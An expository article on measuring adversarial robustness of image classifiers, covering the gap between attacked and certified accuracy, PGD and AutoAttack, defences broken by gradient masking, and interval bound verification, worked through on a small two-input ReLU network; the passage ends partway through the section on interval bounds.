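# Where true robust accuracy lies between attacked and certified accuracy

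## Attacked, certified and true robust accuracy

An image classifier computes a score for each class from a picture's pixel values and predicts the class with the highest score. Its clean accuracy is the share of a test set that it labels correctly. Clean accuracy doesn't measure how the classifier does on pictures that differ slightly from those in the test set, and neural networks do badly on some of those. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described altered images that a person cannot tell from the originals but the network misclassifies. Researchers now call these images adversarial examples. The paper speculated that ordinary testing had missed them because they are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, even though they lie close to virtually every image in it, as fractions lie close to every point on the number line.

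Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, both unchanged and under every change of a permitted size. Nobody can try every change, so researchers bound this share from above and below. An attack searches for a change that causes a wrong label, and the share of inputs still labelled correctly after the attack is an upper bound. A verifier tries to prove that no such change exists, and the share of correctly labelled inputs with a proof is a lower bound. The true value lies between these bounds, which can be far apart.

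Small changes to many pixels can do large damage because they add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), considered a score that is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Changing every pixel by epsilon in the direction that raises the score raises it by epsilon · m · n. With 1,000 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the score rises by 1, although no single pixel has changed noticeably.

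The perturbation set is the set of permitted changes to an image. Here it contains every valid image in which each pixel is within epsilon, the perturbation radius, of the corresponding pixel in the original. The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any one pixel. Other norms include l2, the ordinary Euclidean distance, and l1, the total change (Chen and Liu, *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, 2022). *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, uses l-infinity radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one step of an 8-bit pixel. Real attackers need not respect any such limit, but Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*,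 defend robustness within such a limit as a minimal requirement for safe use.

### The worst-case margin

Most work on verification concerns ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants, and passes each result z through the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer outputs the class scores without applying ReLU. As long as no neuron switches between "off" (output zero) and "on" (output equal to input), the network is a linear function of the pixels. Over a whole perturbation set, where neurons can switch, it is piecewise linear.

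The margin at an image is the true class's score minus the highest score among its rivals. A positive margin means a correct prediction. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, treats verification as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set. The image is robust if this worst-case margin is positive and vulnerable if it is zero or negative (counting ties as failures). The perturbation set includes the unaltered image, so an image that the network already gets wrong is not robust, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

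For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst-case margin is the clean margin minus epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their one-step attack, which moves each pixel by epsilon according to the sign of the gradient, is exact in this case. The attack finds the worst image and the formula proves that no allowed image is worse, so attacked and certified accuracy are equal. ReLU networks with hidden layers have no such formula, and their attacked and certified accuracy can differ.

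What remains available for each input is a pair of bounds on the worst-case margin. The margin at any image in the perturbation set is at least as large as the smallest one, so the most damaging image an attack finds gives an upper bound, U. A verifier computes a lower bound, L:

L ≤ worst-case margin ≤ U

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports both quantities over a range of radii. It computes U with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, which follows the loss gradient step by step inside the perturbation set. If U is zero or negative, the attack has succeeded and the input needs no verification. If L is positive, the verifier has certified the input. If L is zero or negative and U is positive, the input is undecided.

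### Three accuracies and one gap

Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack. It is never lower than true robust accuracy, but it can be higher. Each successful attack rules out an input that really is vulnerable, since running the network on the adversarial example confirms the error. But when an attack fails, the input still counts as correctly classified, even if a better attack would have succeeded.

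Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a given verifier proves robust. It can only err downward, provided that the verifier is sound. Mangal and colleagues define soundness as a one-way implication: if the certifier says yes, the network is robust at that input. A "no" from a sound verifier may mean that the input is vulnerable or merely that the proof did not go through. (Rounding errors and bugs can break either guarantee, a matter for later.)

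Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

attacked − certified = (true − certified) + (attacked − true)

The left-hand side is the gap, which equals the share of undecided inputs. The first bracket is verifier looseness, the share of inputs that are robust but not certified. The second is missed vulnerability, the share of inputs that are vulnerable but not broken by the attack. Neither bracket can be negative.

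Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs. The network misclassifies 400 of them under attack, including any it already got wrong without the attack. A verifier certifies another 450, leaving 150 undecided. Suppose a more powerful method later settles all 150.

| Outcome of attack and verifier | Inputs | What they really are |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified after attack | 400 | vulnerable |
| Certified | 450 | robust |
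| Undecided | 120 | robust |
| Undecided | 30 | vulnerable |

Attacked accuracy is 60% and certified accuracy is 45%. True robust accuracy is 57%, because the 450 certified inputs and 120 of the 150 undecided inputs are robust. The 15-point gap between attacked and certified accuracy consists of 12 points of verifier looseness and 3 points of missed vulnerability. If 30 of the undecided inputs had been robust and 120 vulnerable, true robust accuracy would have been 48%, but attacked and certified accuracy would still have been 60% and 45%. The midpoint, 52.5%, is wrong in both cases.

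Subtracting certified accuracy from attacked accuracy makes sense only when both figures come from the same network, test inputs and radius. Published records for the two usually belong to different networks. Even on one network, certified accuracy depends on the verifier as much as on the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an MNIST example in which a verifier that needed little compute certified 14% of inputs, one that needed more compute and sometimes failed to converge certified 22%, and the two in sequence certified 36%. The network and its upper bound of 48% were the same in all three cases.

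### Other names for the same things

Researchers do not use these names consistently, and two papers use "empirical robust accuracy" for opposite bounds. Mangal and colleagues use it for accuracy under the best available attack, an upper bound. Maleki and Adibi use it for the share of inputs that a verifier certifies, a lower bound, and then shorten it to "robust accuracy".

The term "adversarial accuracy" is also ambiguous. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses it for the true share of robust inputs. Mao and colleagues define it the same way, but the numbers they report under that name come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on that share. The only reliable way to tell what a reported number measures is to check how the paper obtained it.

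Many tables report errors instead of accuracies, which reverses the bounds. Adversarial examples then give the lower bound on the error, and certificates give the upper bound. For one adversarially trained MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues bound the error between 4.21% and 7.21%, so its robust accuracy lies between 92.79% and 95.79%. The sign of the margin also varies between papers. Maleki and Adibi subtract the true class's score from the rival's, so a robust input has a negative worst-case margin, and the verifier must bound it from above.

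### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2. The clean point is (0, 0) and the radius is 1, so each input may take any value in [-1, 1]. There are two hidden neurons, whose inputs are

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

The true class has a constant score c, and its only rival scores ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). The margin is therefore

margin = c − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)

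Each ReLU is the larger of zero and its own input. Their sum is therefore the largest of the four totals that come from choosing zero or the input for each neuron: 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. Written in terms of the inputs,

ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1)

No term in that list exceeds 2 on the square, and 2 is attained at (1, 0), so the worst-case margin is exactly c − 2.

With c = 2.5, the worst-case margin is 0.5 and the input is robust. With c = 1.5, it is −0.5 and the input is vulnerable, with (1, 0) as one adversarial example. The margin at the clean point is c, so the prediction there is correct in both cases and does not show whether the input is robust.

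Both neurons are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be negative or positive within the perturbation set. Here, z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2. A neuron whose input provably keeps one sign is stable, and it behaves as a linear function or a constant zero. Each neuron can output 2, but they cannot both do so at once, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 never exceeds 2. Many problems with verifiers arise because they drop constraints like this one.

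### Verifiers and training methods

An incomplete verifier replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a relaxation, a larger set that is easier to handle. If every point in the relaxation gives the right class, so does every real output, and the input is certified. If some point gives the wrong class, the verifier returns "unknown", because that point may not correspond to any image. More computing time will not change this result if the relaxation stays the same.

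A complete verifier works with the exact set and, given enough time, returns either a proof or an adversarial example. It can do this by splitting the problem by the on or off state of each unstable neuron. The small network has four combinations, and within each the margin is linear and easy to minimise. The minimum is c when both neurons are off and c − 2 in the other three cases, matching the answer above. The number of combinations doubles with every unstable neuron, so practical complete verifiers are designed to avoid checking them all, and users set a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues used a limit of 1,200 seconds per input. With a time limit, a complete verifier leaves some inputs undecided, as an incomplete one does, but raising the limit can settle more of them.

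Training methods divide in the same way. The ideal is to choose weights that minimise the worst-case loss, the largest training penalty anywhere in each input's perturbation set. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss at an image found by an attack, which is a lower bound on the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues' early version mixed clean images with one-step adversarial ones. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.25, it cut the error rate against that same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%, so the improvement came from the search for damaging images. Current practice uses PGD instead of a single step, but a low loss at the images an attack finds still does not rule out a high loss at others.

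Certified training minimises a verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss, which pushes the network towards weights for which that verifier's bounds are tight. The most common method for computing the bound, interval bound propagation, is also the crudest. It tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron through the layers. Mao and colleagues note that the most effective recent methods no longer minimise a true upper bound. One minimises a weighted average of the PGD loss and the interval loss, and this average may be lower than the true worst-case loss. The resulting certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

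### How hard exact verification is

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example in a given perturbation set is NP-complete. For problems in NP, a yes answer always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A fast general method for any NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Katz and colleagues published a proof of the ReLU result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

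Sälzer and Lange used the on or off state of every ReLU as the short proof. They didn't use the more obvious choice, the adversarial image, because nobody had shown that its pixel values can always be written down compactly. Once the ReLU states are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. They also encoded logical formulas as networks to show that the problem is hard even with a single layer.

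The opposite question, whether an input is robust, is in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows this for the l-infinity norm. A successful attacker can prove that an input is not robust by presenting the adversarial example, while a proof of robustness may have to account for an enormous number of cases.

All of this concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no exact verification method is fast on every network and every input. Li and colleagues cite a result that, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a certified radius within a constant fraction of the true one. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that adding a little random noise to every weight does not allow a verifier to run in expected polynomial time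 for every starting network, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, the hard cases do not all depend on finely tuned weights. Soltanalian states explicitly that the theorem does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Fixing the number of inputs d and layers ℓ does help, because one can then enumerate the network's linear pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of pieces at the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) for layers of at most n neurons, and shows that enumeration is essentially the best general strategy under a common complexity assumption. For the two-input network above, the formula gives 2² = 4. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, d is 784 and the bound is too large to be of practical use.

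Verification time therefore has to be measured for each network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, at radius 0.1. The one with certified training had 121 unstable neurons per input on average and took 3.5 seconds, while the adversarially trained one had 546 and took 136 seconds. Solve time correlated more closely with the number of unstable neurons and the number of rival classes not yet ruled out than with the size of the network. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units and certified training, their verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of test inputs at radius 8/255. However, that network misclassifies 73% of clean images, so most inputs needed no proof. Among the images it classifies correctly, about 1.1% were unresolved.

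## Why a failed attack does not show that an input is robust

Exact verification can take minutes per input, so most published figures for robust accuracy come from attacks. Attacks can miss adversarial examples because most of them are local searches. They follow the slope of the loss from a starting point, and the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the loss elsewhere.

### Projected gradient descent

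Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be if it uses only gradients. For the l-infinity norm it works like this:

1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
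4. Project the result back into the perturbation set, by returning any pixel that has strayed too far to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then restart from a new random point.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

x ← project(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x))

The attack succeeds on an input if any restart produces a misclassified image. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class.

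An attack with too few steps or restarts can miss adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples at radius 0.3 and then attacked it with increasing effort. The network correctly classified 95.6% of test images under a single signed gradient step, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Since the network was the same throughout, at least 6.3% of the test images withstood the single step but were still vulnerable.

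To test how much the result depends on the starting point, Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of a few test images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. Madry et al. therefore conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses. They acknowledged that the restarts could have missed isolated points with a much higher loss.

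### PGD on the small network

The earlier two-input network has margin c − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) on the square from −1 to 1. Setting c = 1.5 makes the input vulnerable, and PGD succeeds once it raises the sum of the two ReLUs to 1.5.

The diagonals of the square divide it into four triangles of equal area. A different set of neurons is active in each triangle, so each has a different gradient.

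| Triangle where PGD starts | Neurons on | Direction of each step | End point | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | both | (+1, 0) | the edge x1 = 1 | −0.5 |
| Top | first only | (+1, +1) | the corner (1, 1) | −0.5 |
| Bottom | second only | (+1, −1) | the corner (1, −1) | −0.5 |
| Left | neither | (0, 0) | wherever it started | 1.5 |

For example, an attack with steps of 0.25 might start in the top triangle at (−0.6, 0.8), where the margin is 1.3. The first step leads to (−0.35, 1.05), which the projection moves back to (−0.35, 1). Four more steps along the top edge lead to (0.65, 1), where the margin is −0.15, so the attack succeeds.

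If PGD starts in the left triangle at (−0.6, 0.2), the first neuron's input is −0.4 and the second's is −0.8, so both are off. The margin is 1.5 throughout this triangle, so its gradient is zero and PGD never moves, no matter how many steps it runs.

A random start lands in the left triangle with probability 1/4, and the attack succeeds from anywhere else given enough steps. Restarts therefore help, since the chance that k independent restarts all fail is (1/4)^k, or about one in a thousand for five restarts. The starts must be random because PGD fails every time from the clean image at (0, 0), where both neurons' inputs are zero and most software takes the slope of ReLU to be zero.

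On a real network, nobody knows what share of starts would succeed. If it were one in a thousand, 20 restarts would all fail 98% of the time. They would also all fail if c were 2.5, because no adversarial example would exist.

### Vanishing losses, switching neurons and too few steps

Flat regions are one reason PGD can fail. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) identified three common causes of failure and found them in both ordinary networks and networks with special defences.

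An attack can fail because the loss is so close to zero that its gradient disappears. The cross-entropy gradient weights each rival class by its probability and the true class by 1 minus its probability. If the network is confident enough, the computer rounds these weights to zero. Multiplying both scores of the small network by 100 changes none of its predictions or adversarial examples. But at (−0.6, 0.8) the margin becomes 130 and the rival's probability becomes about e^−130, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent. The computed gradient is zero, so a start that succeeded in five steps before the scaling no longer moves.

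As a remedy, Lee and Chandrakasan propose either dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss or moving the input toward the second most likely class instead of away from the true one. On a plain CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255, targeting the second most likely class raised the success rate of a one-step attack by up to 11 points and that of PGD by up to 4.5.

Another cause is ReLUs that switch on or off during a step, because the gradient describes the network only for the current combination of active neurons. In a one-step attack at 8/255 on that CIFAR-10 network, 7.73% of the ReLUs switched, as did 20.60% of the max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of a group of values. To compensate, Lee and Chandrakasan computed the scores with the real network but the gradient as if each ReLU were softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth curve with a positive slope everywhere. On the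 small network this removes the problem completely, because x1 then increases at every step from every start, and any point with x1 = 1 has a margin of −0.5. On real networks the effect was usually around one point, although one network lost ten points to a one-step attack.

The remaining reason an attack can fail is that it stops too early. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network with an excessive penalty on large weights. Its accuracy against five steps of PGD was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty. With 100 steps, the advantage vanished and the penalised network's accuracy fell below 0.1%. Choosing a better starting direction, by estimating where the loss curves most, lowered its five-step accuracy to 4.82% or 3.60%, depending on the method, with the same amount of computation.

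Such errors can mislead researchers who compare networks. Under ordinary PGD, a network 16 times as wide as another appeared to be 10.14 points more robust. After corrections for vanishing losses and switching neurons, the difference fell to 0.41 points. Most of the apparent benefit of width came from losses too small to give a usable gradient.

Lee and Chandrakasan also compared attacked accuracy with lower bounds from MILP, the exact verification method that Tjeng and colleagues used. The four networks had certified training, and the attack on each network used the radius from its training.

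| Network and radius | MILP lower bound | Ordinary PGD | Corrected PGD | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 52.40% | 54.96% | 54.09% | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 75.81% | 78.96% | 77.35% | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.80% | 51.76% | 51.18% | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.40% | 23.49% | 22.86% | 0.46 |

The corrections lowered attacked accuracy by between 0.58 and 1.61 points. For the network in the first row, MILP gave the exact robust accuracy, so the whole gap between attacked and certified accuracy consists of vulnerable inputs that the attack missed. Ordinary PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 2.56 points, and the corrections removed about a third of that error. In the other rows, some of the remaining gap may consist of robust inputs that the verifier did not finish checking. The attacks were fairly light, with five random starts and only 10 gradient computations on CIFAR-10,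 so a longer run might have achieved part of the improvement without the corrections. The results also don't carry over directly to adversarially trained networks, which have many more unstable neurons for a verifier to handle.

An attack can come close to the smallest adversarial change on average and still overestimate it badly on particular images. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, used an exact solver to find the smallest l2 change that alters the prediction on each of 50 MNIST images, for two networks with at most 65 hidden neurons. On the smaller network, the best existing attack found changes that were 2.7% larger than the optimum on average, but 45% larger on the worst image. The difference was significant for about 30% of the images. If the radius lies between the true smallest change and the one that the attack finds, the image is vulnerable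 but counts as correctly classified. Croce and Hein's own attack, which sampled linear pieces of the network at random and solved for the best point on each, found the optimum for all 50 images, though networks this small have few pieces to search.

### Defences that hid their gradients

Some evaluations of proposed defences have been wrong by much more than a few points. A network masks its gradients if adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. Its attacked accuracy can then be very high without being evidence of robustness.

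Detectors try to flag altered images instead of classifying them correctly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the detectors they examined by adapting their attacks to each one, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows the whole network, but none had a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the conditions set in the original papers.

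One form of masking was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the scores and a smooth ramp to compute the gradient, which they called backward pass differentiable approximation. (Lee and Chandrakasan used softplus in the same way.) On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, the encoding's designers had reported 50% accuracy, or 80% in combination with adversarial training. The new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy under attack, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The designers had trained the network on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a stronger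 one.

Other defences use randomness. One switches off random neurons each time it classifies an image, and another resizes and pads the image by random amounts. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation, and reduced the accuracy of both defences to 0%. The designers of random resizing had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and had dismissed an attack that considered more random choices as computationally impossible.

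PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean each image before classification. The cleaning takes so many successive operations that gradients vanish when propagated back through them. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, which works on a similar principle, was the one defence they defeated only partially, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

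The two defences without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below its claimed level, which was 47% at radius 0.031 for Mądry and colleagues' method and about 15% at radius 0.015 for the other.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They tested five kinds of defence, partly with an attack that needs no gradients. It estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its values at pairs of points a small distance apart in random directions. This attack reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 from 75% to below 10%, and that of JPEG compression on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 15% to 0%. They needed only PGD to defeat a denoiser that had won a competition. Its designers had attacked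 the classifier without the denoiser and then passed the resulting images through both. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75% to 0%.

The fifth defence was adversarial training. Accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under the gradient-free attack, and only 0.2% of images were misclassified under the gradient-free attack but not under PGD. If misleading gradients had caused PGD to miss many adversarial examples, the gradient-free attack should have found more of them. This evidence is indirect, because searching without gradients is inefficient and may miss the same images for other reasons.

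By 2020 nearly all researchers who proposed a defence tested it with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all 13 of the defences they tested, which came from recent leading conferences and were mostly for image classification. One of these defences replaces ReLU with a function that keeps only the k largest values in a layer, which makes the loss change abruptly as the input changes. An adversarially trained network with this defence had a claimed accuracy of 50.0% at radius 8/255, but an attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 random nearby points reduced it to 0.16%.

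An ensemble trained to make its members disagree seemed robust because it had been tested with weak attacks. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.01, using attacks with ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three repetitions per image. They then switched to an attack that starts at a distant misclassified image and moves along the boundary towards the clean image. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack reduced it to 0%.

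Some defences in the set kept much of their accuracy. Mixup inference, which blends the input with other images before classification, fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The network's accuracy without blending was 42.5%, so the attack removed only accuracy that blending had seemed to add. A classifier built from adversarially trained detectors fell from 55% to 37%, and more attack steps and restarts lowered its accuracy by only one more point. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all 13 lost accuracy does not show how often a typical defence would.

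Researchers can look for symptoms of masking without designing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with access.
- Attacks with an unlimited radius still fail on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger radius does not raise the success rate.

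A network can mask its gradients and still pass all of these tests. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient, although some masking does not show these symptoms. The remedies can fail too. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), PGD overestimated the robustness of ensembles because of the averaging that researchers recommend for random defences.

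### AutoAttack

Much of this record comes from badly chosen step sizes, losses and numbers of steps. Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove those choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. The step starts at twice the radius. At set checkpoints the attack halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. In its basic form, this loss is

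−(true class's score − highest rival's score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all the scores by 100 scales the loss's numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same and its gradient does not round to zero. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss that aims for each of nine rival classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary between two classes, using a linear approximation of that boundary. It restarts from random points around the image, at half the distance of the best adversarial example so far (*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, 2019). The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. Because it uses no gradients, it cannot stall on a flat region as PGD does. On the small network with c = 1.5, adversarial points fill 9/64 of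 the square, so a search of random points would soon find one, even starting in the left triangle.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. It measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 points. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight. They also tested nine randomised configurations and found reductions of more than 10 points in seven. The following CIFAR-10 networks, tested at a radius of 8/255 or 0.031, show how much the reductions varied.

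| Defence | Reported accuracy | After the cross-entropy attack alone | After all four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.08% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss with adversarial training | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.48% |
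| Max-Mahalanobis loss alone | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| k largest values instead of ReLU | 52.4% | 39.99% | 18.50% |

In the first two rows, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone is within about two points of accuracy under all four attacks. In the sixth row, accuracy is 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under all four. A large disagreement between attacks on the same network is a strong sign that at least one of them is getting poor gradients.

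Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and say that it is not the ultimate attack. Tramèr and colleagues go further and hold that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, cannot be automated. Results on defences that both groups tested partly support each view, because neither approach reliably gave the lower accuracy. For the defence that keeps the k largest values, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.50% and the tailored attack reduced it to 0.16%. For the adversarially trained version of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, the tailored attack reduced accuracy to 32% and AutoAttack reduced it to 26.3%.

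### Which past failures are relevant to a given network

Past results are strong evidence that a better attack will lower present robustness figures somewhat, since AutoAttack lowered 48 of 49 earlier ones. Whether to expect a fall of 3 points or 60 depends on which past networks are a fair comparison.

"Published defences" is a poor reference class because it mixes networks that resist attack with networks that merely obstruct it. Studies also overlap in the defences they count. Athalye and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues both cover PixelDefend and random resizing, so adding up the broken defences from each paper counts some of them twice.

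Networks with ordinary adversarial training have a much better record. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported, and AutoAttack later lowered it by three points. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the ten with the highest final accuracy lost at most 4.58 points. Ranking by final accuracy favours networks with small losses, so this comparison somewhat understates typical losses. But two networks further down the list, trained with less computationally demanding forms of adversarial training, lost only 2.85 and 4.72 points. In Lee and Chandrakasan's tests at 4/255, their corrections lowered the PGD accuracy of an adversarially trained network by just 0.76 points, from 65.58% to 64.82%. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described adversarial training as empirically robust,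 despite its computational demands and its losses in clean accuracy.

The name of the training method is not enough to define the reference class, however. Feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training both train on perturbed images, though not ones generated by PGD, and they lost 24 and 40 points. Thermometer encoding and the k-largest function were also combined with adversarial training, but attacks still broke them. In all these cases, the attack used in training or testing was a poor match for the network. A better reference class would therefore also depend on whether different losses give similar results when the network is attacked, and whether gradient-free attacks find many adversarial images that gradient-based ones miss.

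By that standard, even well-known adversarially trained networks differ. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient-based parts of AutoAttack reduce accuracy to between 44.28% and 44.75%, while Square Attack reduces it only to 53.10%, as expected, since gradients should help an attack. On their MNIST network the order is reversed. Square Attack reduces accuracy to 88.56%, and the best gradient-based attack reduces it to 90.57%. Square Attack beat every gradient-based attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested and tied on the ninth. MNIST networks thus show a mild form of one symptom of masking, and PGD alone is less reliable for them.

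How far a robust accuracy figure could still fall also depends on how thoroughly it has been tested. A figure from ten steps of PGD may fall a long way under stronger attacks. A figure from AutoAttack already reflects four attacks, so it would fall by tens of points more only if all four shared some failure. The k-largest defence shows that this can happen, but its results contained a clear warning, because accuracy under the individual attacks ranged from 20.44% to 79.28%.

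Failed attacks do not put an upper bound on how many vulnerable inputs remain undiscovered. Exact verification has found adversarial examples that PGD missed. When attacks agree, their results may be close to the truth, or the attacks may all miss the same adversarial examples. Running more attacks of the same kind will not show which is true.

A certificate can show that an input is robust. One of the MNIST networks in Croce and Hein's study used certified training and had a reported attacked accuracy of 96.38% at radius 0.3. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%. The network's certified accuracy was 93.32%, so no future attack can lower the attacked accuracy by more than another 0.64 points.

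## How relaxing one neuron at a time makes a verifier loose

Fast verifiers fail to certify many robust inputs because they save time by ignoring most of the dependencies between neurons. They work out each neuron's worst case separately, then allow for all the worst cases happening at once.

In the same small network, z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and c = 2.5. The margin is 2.5 minus the sum of the two ReLUs. That sum never exceeds 2, so the input is robust. To certify it, a verifier must prove that the sum stays below 2.5.

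### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation tracks only a range of values for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each range as a centre μ and a radius r. For a layer with weights W and constants b,

new centre = W · μ + b

new radius = |W| · r

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends of the range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

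In the small network, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so z1 and z2 have centre 0 and radius 2. ReLU turns the range [−2, 2] into [0, 2], and adding two such ranges gives [0, 4]. The lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown".

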